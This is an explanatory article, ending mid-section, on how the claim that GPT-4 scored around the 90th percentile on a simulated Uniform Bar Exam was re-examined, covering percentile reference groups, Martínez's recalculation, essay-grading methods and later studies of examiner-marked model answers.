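# How headline professional-exam results for language models were revised under scrutiny

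## What was announced, and how do licensing exams work?

Since 2023, AI developers and researchers have announced that language models can pass the exams people take to become lawyers, doctors and other professionals. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The best-known announcement came on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, meaning that about 90% of some group of human test takers had scored lower. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile.

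Other researchers soon checked this result and others like it by recalculating the ranks, repeating the runs, reviewing the marking and searching for leaked questions. The models of 2026 far exceed GPT-4 on exams of this kind, so whether a language model can pass them is no longer in dispute. How well the people who made the original claims supported them is still an open question.

### Who ran the test

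Outside groups ran the bar exam for OpenAI, which credited "our collaborators at CaseText and Stanford CodeX" in one sentence of an appendix. Casetext was a legal software company, and CodeX is Stanford's centre for legal informatics. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out, Casetext had launched CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers to review documents, check contracts and draft research memos. After GPT-4's release, Casetext confirmed that CoCounsel ran on it, as the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported.

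*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a 2023 draft by Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, gave the full account of the test. Gao and Arredondo worked at Casetext, which Arredondo had co-founded. Katz, Bommarito and Arredondo were affiliated with CodeX, and Katz was also a law professor at Illinois Tech's Chicago-Kent College of Law. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and the team thanked two OpenAI staff members for their help.

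So half of the people who measured GPT-4's performance in law worked for a company that was selling GPT-4 to lawyers. They disclosed their affiliations on the paper's first page, and Casetext itself advertised that two of its team had co-written the study. A commercial interest does not make a score wrong. Katz and colleagues also published far more about their method than OpenAI did, and put their essay questions and the model's answers online. But the result was not independent, and that matters most where the authors had to use their own judgement, especially on the essays, which two of them marked.

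The bar exam was "simulated" because GPT-4 answered published questions rather than taking part in a real sitting. The multiple-choice half was a full-length practice exam that anyone can buy, made up of official past questions. The written half used the July 2022 questions, which many state bars post on their websites.

### The Uniform Bar Exam

Each US state decides who may practise law there, but most now use a common test, the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and 41 jurisdictions used it in 2023. The exam takes twelve hours over two days.

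| Part | What candidates do | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essays | 3 hours | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The MBE makes up half of the total. Each question describes an invented dispute, often with irrelevant facts, and offers four answers. Only 175 of the 200 questions count, because NCBE is trying out the other 25 for future use. The essays and practical tasks make up the other half, called the written component. In an essay, candidates read about a page of facts and answer several legal questions from memory. In a practical task, they get a file of documents and a small library of statutes and cases, some of it useless,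 and have 90 minutes to write something a new lawyer might have to write. One July 2022 task was a memo to a partner about a marriage that might have to be annulled, and candidates first had to work out which state's law applied.

The points in the table are scaled scores, not percentages of correct answers. Examiners convert raw marks to scaled scores so that a given score represents the same level of performance however hard that sitting's questions were. Katz and colleagues estimate that about 62% correct on the MBE gives a scaled score of 136 out of 200, which would put a candidate on course to pass almost anywhere. Graders appointed by each state mark the written component. NCBE then scales those marks to the MBE and calculates the total, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*.

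Each state also sets its own pass mark. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, the marks ranged from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, with New York and Illinois at 266. Arizona lowered its mark to 270 that July, according to NCBE. Passing depends on the total score, and in general no part has its own minimum, so a candidate can make up for weak essays on the multiple-choice questions.

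Candidates pass a licensing exam if they score at or above the pass mark, regardless of how they rank against other candidates. Rank doesn't matter because the exam is meant to test whether someone is competent to practise. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018) describes the pass mark as the basic level of competence that the public can expect of someone entering the profession. If the mark is too low, clients get bad lawyers, and if it is too high, competent people cannot work and legal help becomes more expensive. Panels of practitioners, judges and examiners recommend where the mark should fall, and Kane and Kane say that such marks are "set rather than 'found'".

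A percentile also depends on its reference group, the people whose scores it is computed against. Schwartz (2026), who heads NCBE's work on test measurement, warns that candidates with similar scaled scores can get very different percentiles in February and July, because different people sit the two exams. In 2023 the average UBE score was 260.9 in February and 281.8 in July, so a score of 298 was 37 points above the February average but only 16 above the July average. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret unless its reference group is named.

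Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that neither NCBE nor the states release percentiles for the UBE, the exam that GPT-4 took, and that almost all states publish only pass rates, since only passing matters for a licence or a job. NCBE has published how many candidates fell into each ten-point score band in 2023, so an outsider can work out an approximate rank, but still has to choose which sitting and which group of candidates to use for the comparison.

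The exam is being replaced by the NextGen UBE. NCBE (2026) announced that ten jurisdictions would hold the first sitting in July 2026. The new exam is scored from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* warns against comparing its scores directly with those from the old exam. The new score reports include the percentage of candidates who scored lower, with a caution against comparing that percentage across sittings.

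### How GPT-4's points add up

Katz and colleagues arrived at 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, probably because they ran the multiple-choice questions several times with different prompts (the text given to the model, including instructions) and used the average. That average was 75.7% correct. In a footnote, they add that the best combination of prompt and settings would have given 298 or more.

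That 75.7% became 157 scaled points. For the written answers, they gave GPT-4 an average mark of 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks. Since 4.2 is 70% of 6, the essays earned 84 of 120 points and the practical tasks 56 of 80. These figures match a simple proportional conversion, without the scaling NCBE applies at a real sitting. The 140 written points are therefore an estimate of what the answers would have earned, even if the marks themselves were right.

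GPT-4 earned more than half the points it needed to pass from the multiple-choice section, the MBE. With 157 points from that section, it needed 109 written points to pass in New York and 116 in Arizona, the strictest state. An average mark of about 3.5 out of 6 on the written answers would have been enough in Arizona. Katz and colleagues also say that the model would probably have passed in some or all states even with much weaker written answers.

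The publicity blurred these distinctions. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, dated 15 March 2023, stated that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", above an average of 68 percent and good enough for the 90th percentile. The 75 percent is the share of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 got right, and the 68 percent is the human average on the same kind of question. The 90th percentile refers to the combined score on all three parts. A reader would naturally take all three figures as describing one result on the whole exam, essays included. The mistake is easy to miss because 297 out of 400 happens to be about 74%, and because the correct figures, nearly 76% on the MBE and 297 overall, appear further down the page.

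OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure was for the whole UBE, but even the bar examiners misreported it. Oranje (2023), replying to OpenAI in *AI and the Bar Exam* as NCBE's managing director of assessment programs, described it as a score on the multiple-choice part.

### The medical licensing exam

The other exam that features most in these announcements is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the sciences behind medicine, and Step 2 has about 316 on caring for patients under supervision. Step 3, which candidates can take only after earning a medical degree, covers unsupervised practice. It takes two days and has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 timed cases simulated on a computer. The Federation of State Medical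 Boards and the testing organisation NBME own the exam and report results to the state medical boards, which license doctors. Step 1 results have been pass or fail only since January 2022, according to AMA's *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*. The live questions are confidential, but the program publishes more than 100 free sample questions for each Step. Researchers who want to test a model therefore usually use sample questions or MedQA, a public dataset of questions in the USMLE style. The percentage a model gets right on either is not a USMLE result.

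### Four claims in one headline

An announcement such as "GPT-4 passes the bar exam in the top 10%" can contain four separate claims, and evidence that settles one may have little bearing on another.

The most modest claim is a raw score, meaning the number of questions the model got right or the marks its essays received. To support it, the tester has to show which questions the model answered, what prompt it received, how many times they ran the test and who marked the answers. A multiple-choice score is fairly simple to support, because software can check the answers against a key. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Katz and colleagues (2024) specify three runs for each set of prompts and settings, and report the average. An essay mark depends on the marker as well as the answer.

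To establish a pass, someone also has to convert the raw marks to the exam's own scale, as the examiners would, and compare the total with a real pass mark. GPT-4's score of 297 leaves some room for error, since a score 24 points lower would still pass in every UBE state.

Rank changes much more easily. Losing the same 24 points would take GPT-4 from well above the July 2023 average to below it. Even if the score is right, the rank depends on the reference group. Martínez accepted OpenAI's 298 for the sake of argument and still put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. A claim about rank therefore needs a named group and the scores of the people in it.

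The largest claim is that the model is fit to practise. Katz and colleagues came close to making it when they concluded that language models can "meet the standard applied to human lawyers in nearly all jurisdictions". Illinois Tech went further and announced proof that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". But human lawyers must do more than pass the UBE. Katz and colleagues explain in the same paper that the typical candidate has first completed at least seven years of higher education, and that states often add requirements such as a separate exam in professional responsibility. They also warned that GPT-4 might invent sources, misread facts or fail to follow ethical rules, and advised keeping a person involved in its use. OpenAI called GPT-4 "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" in the same abstract that announced the bar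 result.

Some evidence links people's exam results to the quality of their later work. USMLE cites NBME research in which better exam performance was associated with better patient outcomes. Those doctors had also examined patients and worked under supervision in medical school, and the exam score was one of several signs that they had learned from their training. A model can reach the same score without that training, so researchers would have to measure its work to show that its score also predicts good work.

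## Where did the "90th percentile" come from, and what should it have been?

OpenAI gave no source for its bar exam percentile. In an appendix on scoring, it said it used "the most recently available score distributions for test-takers of each exam type" and listed sources for the SAT, AP exams, the GRE and a biology olympiad, but not for the bar exam. OpenAI also called its percentiles conservative, because it plotted the bottom of the range whenever a score spanned several percentiles. It gave a single figure for the bar exam, so this precaution made no difference there.

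Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found the figure odd because of other results in OpenAI's own table. GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, a far larger gain than on any other test. On the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at the 88th. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 in the writing tests. Both models scored at about the 54th percentile on GRE Writing, and both got the same low mark in AP English Language.

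### The chart in the footnote

Katz and colleagues, who ran the test, wrote in a footnote to their March 2023 draft that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", while ChatGPT's was below the 10th. They said the chart was generally available online but did not specify its state or date.

Since the bar examiners publish no percentiles for the UBE, Martínez looked at what a person searching online would find. The best-known charts came from Illinois, which used its own bar exam until 2019, according to UIC Law's *Overview of Illinois Bar Exam*. That exam was similar to the UBE and also scored out of 400, and the state's admissions board published the percentile for each score. Martínez compared the last February chart, from 2019, with the last July chart, from 2018. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in February and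 the 70th in July. GPT-4's 298 is therefore just short of the 90th percentile in February and at about the 68th in July. The February figure fits the wording of the footnote.

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) supports this reading, reporting that the original researchers had cited the February 2019 exam in Illinois as the benchmark.

They may well have picked the February chart innocently. Illinois stopped publishing its charts when it adopted the UBE in July 2019, so the February 2019 chart, though four years old, was the newest available when GPT-4 came out. Exam tutors also passed such charts around without much explanation. *UBE Percentiles*, from the bar-preparation company JD Advising, presents Illinois figures as a guide to any UBE score and says that "the numbers do not change drastically between administrations". It does not say which sitting the figures come from, but its two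 worked examples put a score of 230 at the 9th percentile and 260 at the 44th, which match the February figures in Martínez's comparison. The July figures are the 4th and the 27th.

OpenAI's figure for the older model, GPT-3.5, doesn't fit either chart. OpenAI put the model's score of 213 at about the 10th percentile, but Martínez puts it at about the 2nd in February and the 1st in July. OpenAI may have simplified "approaching the 90th" and "below the 10th" to the 90th and 10th percentiles.

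Some who repeated the claim kept its hedge. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* credited the estimate to Katz and Bommarito and wrote that the score "approaches" the 90th percentile. Casetext dropped the hedge and announced that GPT-4 "scored in the 90th percentile". Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, where Katz also held a post, published a different number and did not explain the difference. Its announcement, *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, matches Illinois Tech's press release almost word for word and has the same 75 and 68 percent, but it places GPT-4 in the "top 15% of human test takers". The top 15% starts at 290 points on the February chart and at roughly 314 on the July chart, so neither chart accounts for that number.

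### Why February makes a score look better

People who fail the bar exam in July can try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who sat the February 2021 exam had taken it before, according to figures Martínez cites. Repeat takers do worse. At the state's February 2023 exam, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers.

The gap between February and July takers also appears nationally. The Bar Examiner's *2019 Statistics* reports that 21,935 people took the bar exam in February 2019 and 46% passed, while 46,370 took it in July and 64% passed. Ranking GPT-4 on a February 2019 chart therefore compares it with the smaller and weaker of the year's two groups.

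On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July. The state's pass mark was 266, so the middle February candidate narrowly failed and the middle July candidate passed comfortably. The multiple-choice half, the MBE, shows the same shift. A tutor's blog post, *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), reports that an MBE score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and at the 73rd in February 2019, so the same score ranked 24 percentile points higher in February.

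To reach the 90th percentile on the July chart, GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points, 22 more than OpenAI reported.

### How Martínez recalculated the rank

The July chart also includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower on the MBE than first-time takers. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers only, which also avoids counting anyone twice. He had no published distribution of their UBE scores, so he estimated one.

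He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, define the curve. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean.

To estimate the mean, he started with the bar examiners' mean MBE score for first-time takers, 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, so he assumed the same average there. Adding the two halves gives 287.6.

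For the standard deviation, he worked backwards from a pass rate, using this formula:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) ÷ z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark, and the share of people who failed determines it. If 31% of people fall below some score, a normal curve puts that score about half a standard deviation below the mean, so z is about −0.5. Martínez used the pass mark and first-time pass rate of New York, the state with the most candidates. He does not state the resulting standard deviation, but his percentile table implies that it is about 35. In the table, 31% of first-time takers scored below 270, which is 17.6 points, or about half a standard deviation, below the mean.

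Readers can check the main result using the mean and standard deviation. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean. About 62% of a normal curve lies below that point, which puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

Martínez then compared GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers. He removed every first-time taker who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, which left 69% of the group. Of the original group, 62% scored below GPT-4's 298 and 31% scored below 270, so 31% scored between the two. Dividing 31 by 69 gives 45%, which puts GPT-4 at about the 45th percentile of those who passed.

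He repeated the exercise for each half of the exam. OpenAI's 298 combines 158 points on the MBE and 140 on the written component.

| Reference group | Basis | Overall (298) | MBE (158) | Written (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | Illinois chart, 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | Illinois chart, 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | Martínez's model | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
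| First-time takers who passed | Martínez's model | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 scored well above average on multiple-choice questions compared with all four groups, but on the written half it ranked slightly below the middle of the July takers and near the bottom of those who passed. These ranks are based on the original authors' essay marks, which Martínez also doubts.

The abstract and discussion of Martínez's paper put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of those who passed, but the results section and its table put it at the 45th. The calculation above supports the 45th. In his longer table of scores, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300. The 48th is probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of his May 2023 working paper put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-time takers and the 48th of those who passed. He later changed how he estimated the standard deviation,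 and the 63rd became the 62nd, but the 48th stayed in the abstract.

### Does the correction hold up?

Martínez relied on several assumptions, and some are doubtful. For the overall rank they turn out to matter very little.

The mean of 143.8 for first-time takers on the MBE looks sound. If 23% of July candidates are repeat takers who score 16 points lower on the MBE, the average for all July candidates would be about 140, or 280 on the whole exam. That is close to the actual UBE average of 281.8 in July 2023.

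The standard deviation is less reliable, because Martínez combined a national mean with New York's pass rate. If the state's first-time takers are stronger or weaker than the country's, his estimate is wrong. His tables also imply a standard deviation of about 17.6 for each half of the exam, which would produce a total of 35 only if nearly everyone did equally well on both halves. Martínez expects the two scores to be related but not identical. However, GPT-4's score is so close to the mean that the standard deviation hardly affects its rank. A standard deviation of 30 would put 298 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th.

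Real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly either. The July chart from Illinois records what candidates actually scored, so we can compare the two. A normal curve with the chart's median of 282 and a standard deviation of 35 puts a score of 300 at the 70th percentile, the same as the chart. It puts 330 at about the 91st percentile, while the chart puts it at the 96th. Martínez's method would therefore underrate a very high score, but it works well in the range where GPT-4 scored.

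The two charts have a different weakness because Illinois was not yet using the UBE. JD Advising's *I Failed The Illinois Bar Exam. What Should I Do?* explains that under the old system the MBE already counted for half of the total, but essays counted for 40% and the practical task for 10%, where the UBE has 30% and 20%. Some of the essays were also Illinois's own. The different weights would not have changed GPT-4's total, because it averaged 4.2 on both kinds of writing. Illinois's candidates may have differed from UBE candidates more than its exam differed from the UBE. But using the national July 2023 average of 281.8 with the same standard deviation of 35 again puts a score of 298 at the 68th percentile, so the old Illinois chart doesn't seem to have misled Martínez.

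The figures for people who passed deserve more caution because they depend on the passing score, which varies by state. Martínez used 270. On his model, GPT-4 would be at about the 51st percentile of those who passed in a state with a passing score of 260, and at about the 42nd where it was 273. The evidence is only precise enough to say that GPT-4 was about average among those who passed.

The least reliable number in the table is the 15th percentile for writing. To get it, Martínez treated everyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed the exam and removed them. Many of them would have passed, because a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays, and leaving them out makes GPT-4's writing look worse by comparison. Martínez admits that the assumption is implausible but expects an error on one half to cancel out an error on the other, which doesn't seem right. If, for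 illustration, scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together, the same bell-curve model would put GPT-4's written score at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, and its MBE percentile would barely change. GPT-4 would still rank well below most new lawyers on writing, but not quite as far below as the abstract suggests.

### Which group fits which claim?

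OpenAI wrote "test takers" without specifying a sitting or limiting the group to first-time candidates. Taken literally, that means everyone who sat the exam in a year. GPT-4's score was at about the 89th percentile on the February chart and the 68th on the July chart. February takers were about 32% of the 2019 total, so the weighted average is roughly the 75th percentile for the year, though this applies Illinois percentiles to national numbers and counts some people twice. If the claim is about a single sitting, July is the natural choice, because about two thirds of candidates take the exam then. The 68th percentile is the best replacement for OpenAI's figure, since it comes from a record of real scores and keeps to OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI could fairly have said in its headline that GPT-4 scored in the top third of July test takers.

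GPT-4 should be ranked against first-time takers if the claim is about new law graduates, and against people who passed if the claim is about lawyers. Martínez drew the same distinction at a New York State Bar Association course, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024). Even the people who passed were only just qualifying, so a rank among them can't show how GPT-4 compares with lawyers who have practised for ten years.

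Martínez also pointed out at that event that bar candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so they have little reason to prepare for a higher score. He compared them to someone who has to run a seven-minute mile to get into the military and sees no point in training to run faster. A candidate who scores 285 may have been capable of 310. If so, all the percentiles in the table, including the corrected ones, overstate how GPT-4 compares with what people could do if rank mattered to them.

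Scaled scores show progress from one model to the next better than percentiles do. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5. That gain equals 80 percentile points in OpenAI's table, 67 against July takers, 60 against first-time takers and 45 against those who passed. Martínez calls the improvement impressive on any of these measures.

### The reply, and what was corrected

At the end of May 2023, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by their conclusions and by the 90th percentile. They called the figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic, so more recent candidates would presumably have been easier to beat. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of regularly published score distributions makes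 it hard to turn a UBE score into a percentile. They also said that the final version of their paper would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding that have arisen in public discourse". OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Neither reason answers the main objection, which is that they used a February chart. The scores also give little support to the point about the pandemic, since the national July average in 2023 was almost the same as the Illinois median in July 2018. Higher essay marks would have raised GPT-4's rank, but to reach the 90th percentile on the July chart it would have needed about 162 written points rather than 140. By the authors' own conversion, that is an average mark of nearly 4.9 out of 6, and Katz and colleagues still report 4.2 in the journal version.

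OpenAI did not change its claim. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* accepted Martínez's paper in January 2024, eight months after he posted it online. The 4 March 2024 version of OpenAI's technical report still places GPT-4 in the "top 10% of test takers" in its abstract and at "~90th" in its table of results, with no source or qualification added.

Katz and colleagues published their final version in April 2024. Its main text gives no percentile for the whole exam and mentions GPT-4's "high MBE percentile" only in passing. The two total scores still have notes, as they did in the draft. The reference list includes Martínez's working paper, and its place in the numbering suggests that the authors cite it in one of those notes. In the main text, they neither respond to his argument nor withdraw the 90th percentile. They removed the draft's statement that language models can meet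 the standard for human lawyers in nearly all jurisdictions, but kept the claim that GPT-4 passes in every state that uses the UBE.

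## Who graded the essays, and can the marks be trusted?

The corrected percentiles are all based on OpenAI's score of 298. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the exam, he got almost exactly the same result as the original team. The other 140 points, for the essays and practical tasks, depend on how two members of that team judged GPT-4's writing.

### How the original team marked the answers

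Katz and colleagues identify the two graders only as a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions. The graders compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which real candidates wrote and state bars published after the exam, and then gave marks out of 6.

| July 2022 question | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Essay: contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
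| Essay: corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Essay: trusts and estates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Essay: civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Essay: real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Practical task: family law | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Practical task: criminal law and ethics | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The published answers are a poor standard for grading because nobody outside the examining board knows what marks they received. They came from Maryland, and Martínez points out that the state's examiners describe them as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. An answer slightly weaker than a published one might deserve a 5 if the published one earned a 6, but only a 4 if it earned a 5. One mark matters a good deal because, under Katz and colleagues' conversion, raising the average mark by one adds about 33 points to the score on the written half of the exam.

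GPT-4 also had a slightly different task from the human candidates. The evidence question describes a gang shooting and asks how the court should rule on three defence objections. Candidates have half an hour to read the facts and address all three in one essay. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 the facts three times, each time with a single objection reworded as a full question, because they had found that the models wrote more detailed answers this way. They also split up the practical tasks. The family-law task asks for one memo on four issues, but GPT-4 wrote about each issue in a separate run.

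Katz and colleagues disclosed this and called it a small modification. It probably helped GPT-4, though, because bar graders look at how well candidates organise an answer and can't give credit for an issue that a candidate ran out of time to discuss. GPT-4 didn't have to plan a whole essay or divide up a half hour.

The two graders found serious mistakes. GPT-4 misidentified who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, and it gave the wrong answer on whether a federal court could still hear a case after another party joined. It also misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also struggle with. Katz and colleagues point out that most people who pass the bar exam make mistakes in their essays too.

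To check their marks, they gave blinded samples of the models' answers to peers, whose assessments "met or exceeded" their own. This is the best evidence that the marks were fair. However, they don't say how many peers took part, how many answers each one read or how closely the peers agreed, and they don't mention mixing in answers from real candidates. Someone who reads only the models' answers can judge whether they are good, but has little basis for estimating how many candidates would have done better.

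### How bar examiners mark the same questions

The states mark their own candidates' papers, but NCBE supplies the grading materials. For each essay question, its drafting committee writes an analysis of the legal issues and how a candidate might resolve them. In *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests*, Olson (2019) says that graders also get one or two pages of guidelines on telling stronger answers from weaker ones. Olson, who ran NCBE's essay and performance test programme, says that whoever leads the training on a question first reads at least 30 real answers to it.

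NCBE holds the training on the weekend after the exam. Graders mark real answers from around the country, and those whose marks differ from the rest may have to explain them to the group. Back in their own states, they calibrate by practising on shared papers until they give the same mark for the same quality of work. Olson recommends reviewing at least 30 papers before any marks count, stopping after every five or so to settle disagreements. She also suggests putting some of these papers back into the pile later, with the marks hidden, to check whether a grader has become harsher or more lenient.

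Martínez criticises Katz and colleagues for leaving out nearly all of this. They report no rubric, and their graders report no training in bar exam marking and did not calibrate on a shared set of papers. He also objects that the first round of marking was not blind. Blind marking was clearly possible, because an earlier test of ChatGPT on law school exams by Choi and colleagues, which he cites, had used it.

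He slightly overstates how strict official grading is. He treats training and the 30-paper exercise as requirements, but Olson calls the exercise recommended practice, and Gundersen (2016), in *It's All Relative*, says graders "may attend" the training. Official marks contain errors too. The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* acknowledges that some misgrading is likely in almost every jurisdiction, because graders misread the guidance, get tired or lose concentration.

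Martínez did not re-mark GPT-4's answers either. He gives good reasons to doubt the 140 points, but they don't show that the true score was lower.

### Why an average of 4.2 need not be worth 140 points

Katz and colleagues converted 4.2 out of 6 into 140 points by simple proportion. Even if the marks were right, the examiners would not have done this, because a mark out of 6 has no fixed value in points in the official system.

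Gundersen explains that graders rank papers against each other. The best papers in a grader's pile should get a 6 even if none covers every issue, and the weakest should get a 1 even if they contain some good work. A 4 therefore means an answer was somewhat better than most. Katz and colleagues write that a 4 generally counts as a pass, but Olson tells graders not to treat the step from 3 to 4 as the line between failing and passing.

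NCBE then adjusts the written scores so that they have the same average and the same spread as the MBE scores in that state. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

scaled written score = MBE mean + MBE standard deviation × (candidate's mark − mean mark) ÷ standard deviation of marks

The MBE can serve as the anchor because its scores are comparable from one sitting to the next, and because candidates who do well on it also tend to do well on the written half. Gundersen puts the correlation between the two halves above 0.80 after correcting for the unreliability of both measures.

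Some invented but plausible figures show how much this matters. Suppose that candidates in one state average 3.5 across the eight written answers, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 140 on the MBE, with a standard deviation of 17. GPT-4's 4.2 would be 0.7 marks, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, above the average. That is worth about 15 points on the MBE scale, so official scaling would give GPT-4 a written score of 155 rather than the 140 it gets from the simple conversion. The simple conversion would also give an average candidate only 117 points, 23 fewer than official scaling would.

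If official graders would also have given GPT-4 a 4.2, Katz and colleagues probably gave it too few points. That argument would have defended their percentile better than the ones they gave Reuters. With 155 written points, GPT-4 would have scored 312, at about the 84th percentile on the July chart from Illinois.

But the two authors gave their 4.2 without marking a pile of candidates' papers, so nobody knows what they would have given an average candidate. If they would have given 4.6, the same formula puts GPT-4's writing below average, at about 132 points. The error could have gone in either direction, and the published marks are not enough to tell which.

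### How far off would the marks have to be?

Under Katz and colleagues' conversion, an error of 0.3 in the average written mark changes the total score by 10 points. The table holds GPT-4's MBE score at 157, varies the average written mark, and uses percentiles from Martínez.

| Average written mark | Written points | Total | Percentile, July takers | Percentile, first-time takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
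| 4.9 | 163 | 320 | 90th | 82nd |
| 4.6 | 153 | 310 | 82nd | 74th |
| 4.3 | 143 | 300 | 70th | 64th |
| 4.0 | 133 | 290 | 59th | 53rd |
| 3.7 | 123 | 280 | 48th | 41st |
| 3.4 | 113 | 270 | 37th | 31st |

At the most common pass mark, 270, GPT-4 passes in every row. It would have failed only if the two graders had overrated it by more than 0.8 of a mark on average across all eight answers. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. Official scaling might have left even more room for error. With the invented figures above, GPT-4's average could have fallen to about 2.2 before its total dropped below 270.

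GPT-4's rank is much less secure. If the graders were too generous by half a mark, which is easy to imagine without a rubric, it drops from the top third of July takers to about the middle. If they were too harsh by the same amount, it rises to about the 84th percentile. The corrected figures, the 62nd and 68th percentiles, therefore look more precise than they are.

One of Martínez's own examples exaggerates the effect. He supposes that GPT-4 scored nine points lower on the essays and says it would then drop to the 31st percentile of July takers, the 24th of first-time takers and below the 5th of licensed attorneys. Because he is discussing OpenAI's claim about the whole exam, readers would take these as overall ranks, but they match only the written half. In his table for first-time takers, a written score of 130 is at the 22nd percentile and 135 at the 31st, so the reduced score of 131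 would be close to the 24th.

Taking nine points off the total leaves 289. Martínez's tables put that score at about the 58th percentile among July test-takers, the 52nd among first-time takers and the 30th among those who passed. GPT-4 would drop by 10 to 15 percentile points, rather than nearly 40.

### What examiners made of AI answers

Martínez also cites a 2023 paper by Blair-Stanek and colleagues that lists GPT-4's law school grades in its title. The model earned a B in tax and in partnership tax, a B-minus in property, a C in law and economics, and a C-minus in criminal law, which Martínez describes as below-average performance. Law school exams differ from the bar exam, so the grades don't establish what GPT-4's bar essays deserved, but they fit better with a middling written score than with a place in the top 10%.

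Official examiners have since marked answers by newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Only lawyers with at least five years of practice can apply. The researchers, who had not seen the questions in advance, ran the models after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits. Unlike the candidates, the models could search a database of statutes and past rulings.

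GPT-4.1 got 74% of the multiple-choice questions right, close to GPT-4's result on the MBE. For the written part, each model drafted a judgment, which the official committee marked out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 30 and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, scored 8. All three got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, because they applied the wrong ones, cited some that did not exist or only repeated those in the case description. The committee found that GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic at first glance but that a careful reading showed its reasoning to be unsound.

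Bar candidates who score well on multiple-choice questions usually write well too, but these models did not, so a good multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee that a model can write well. However, the committee marked only three scripts, in a specialised area of Polish law, and its members knew that an AI had written them. The researchers had wanted blind marking, but confidentiality rules prevented it. The committee insisted that the answers were so much worse than the human ones that knowing made no difference.

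Examiners in Thailand marked essays by language models without knowing it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock bar exam to 42 students and practitioners and eight language models. The examiners wrote its three essay questions for this exam, so no model could have seen them before. The students wrote by hand under supervision. The researchers put the models' answers into the same kind of booklet and shuffled them in with the rest without telling the examiners.

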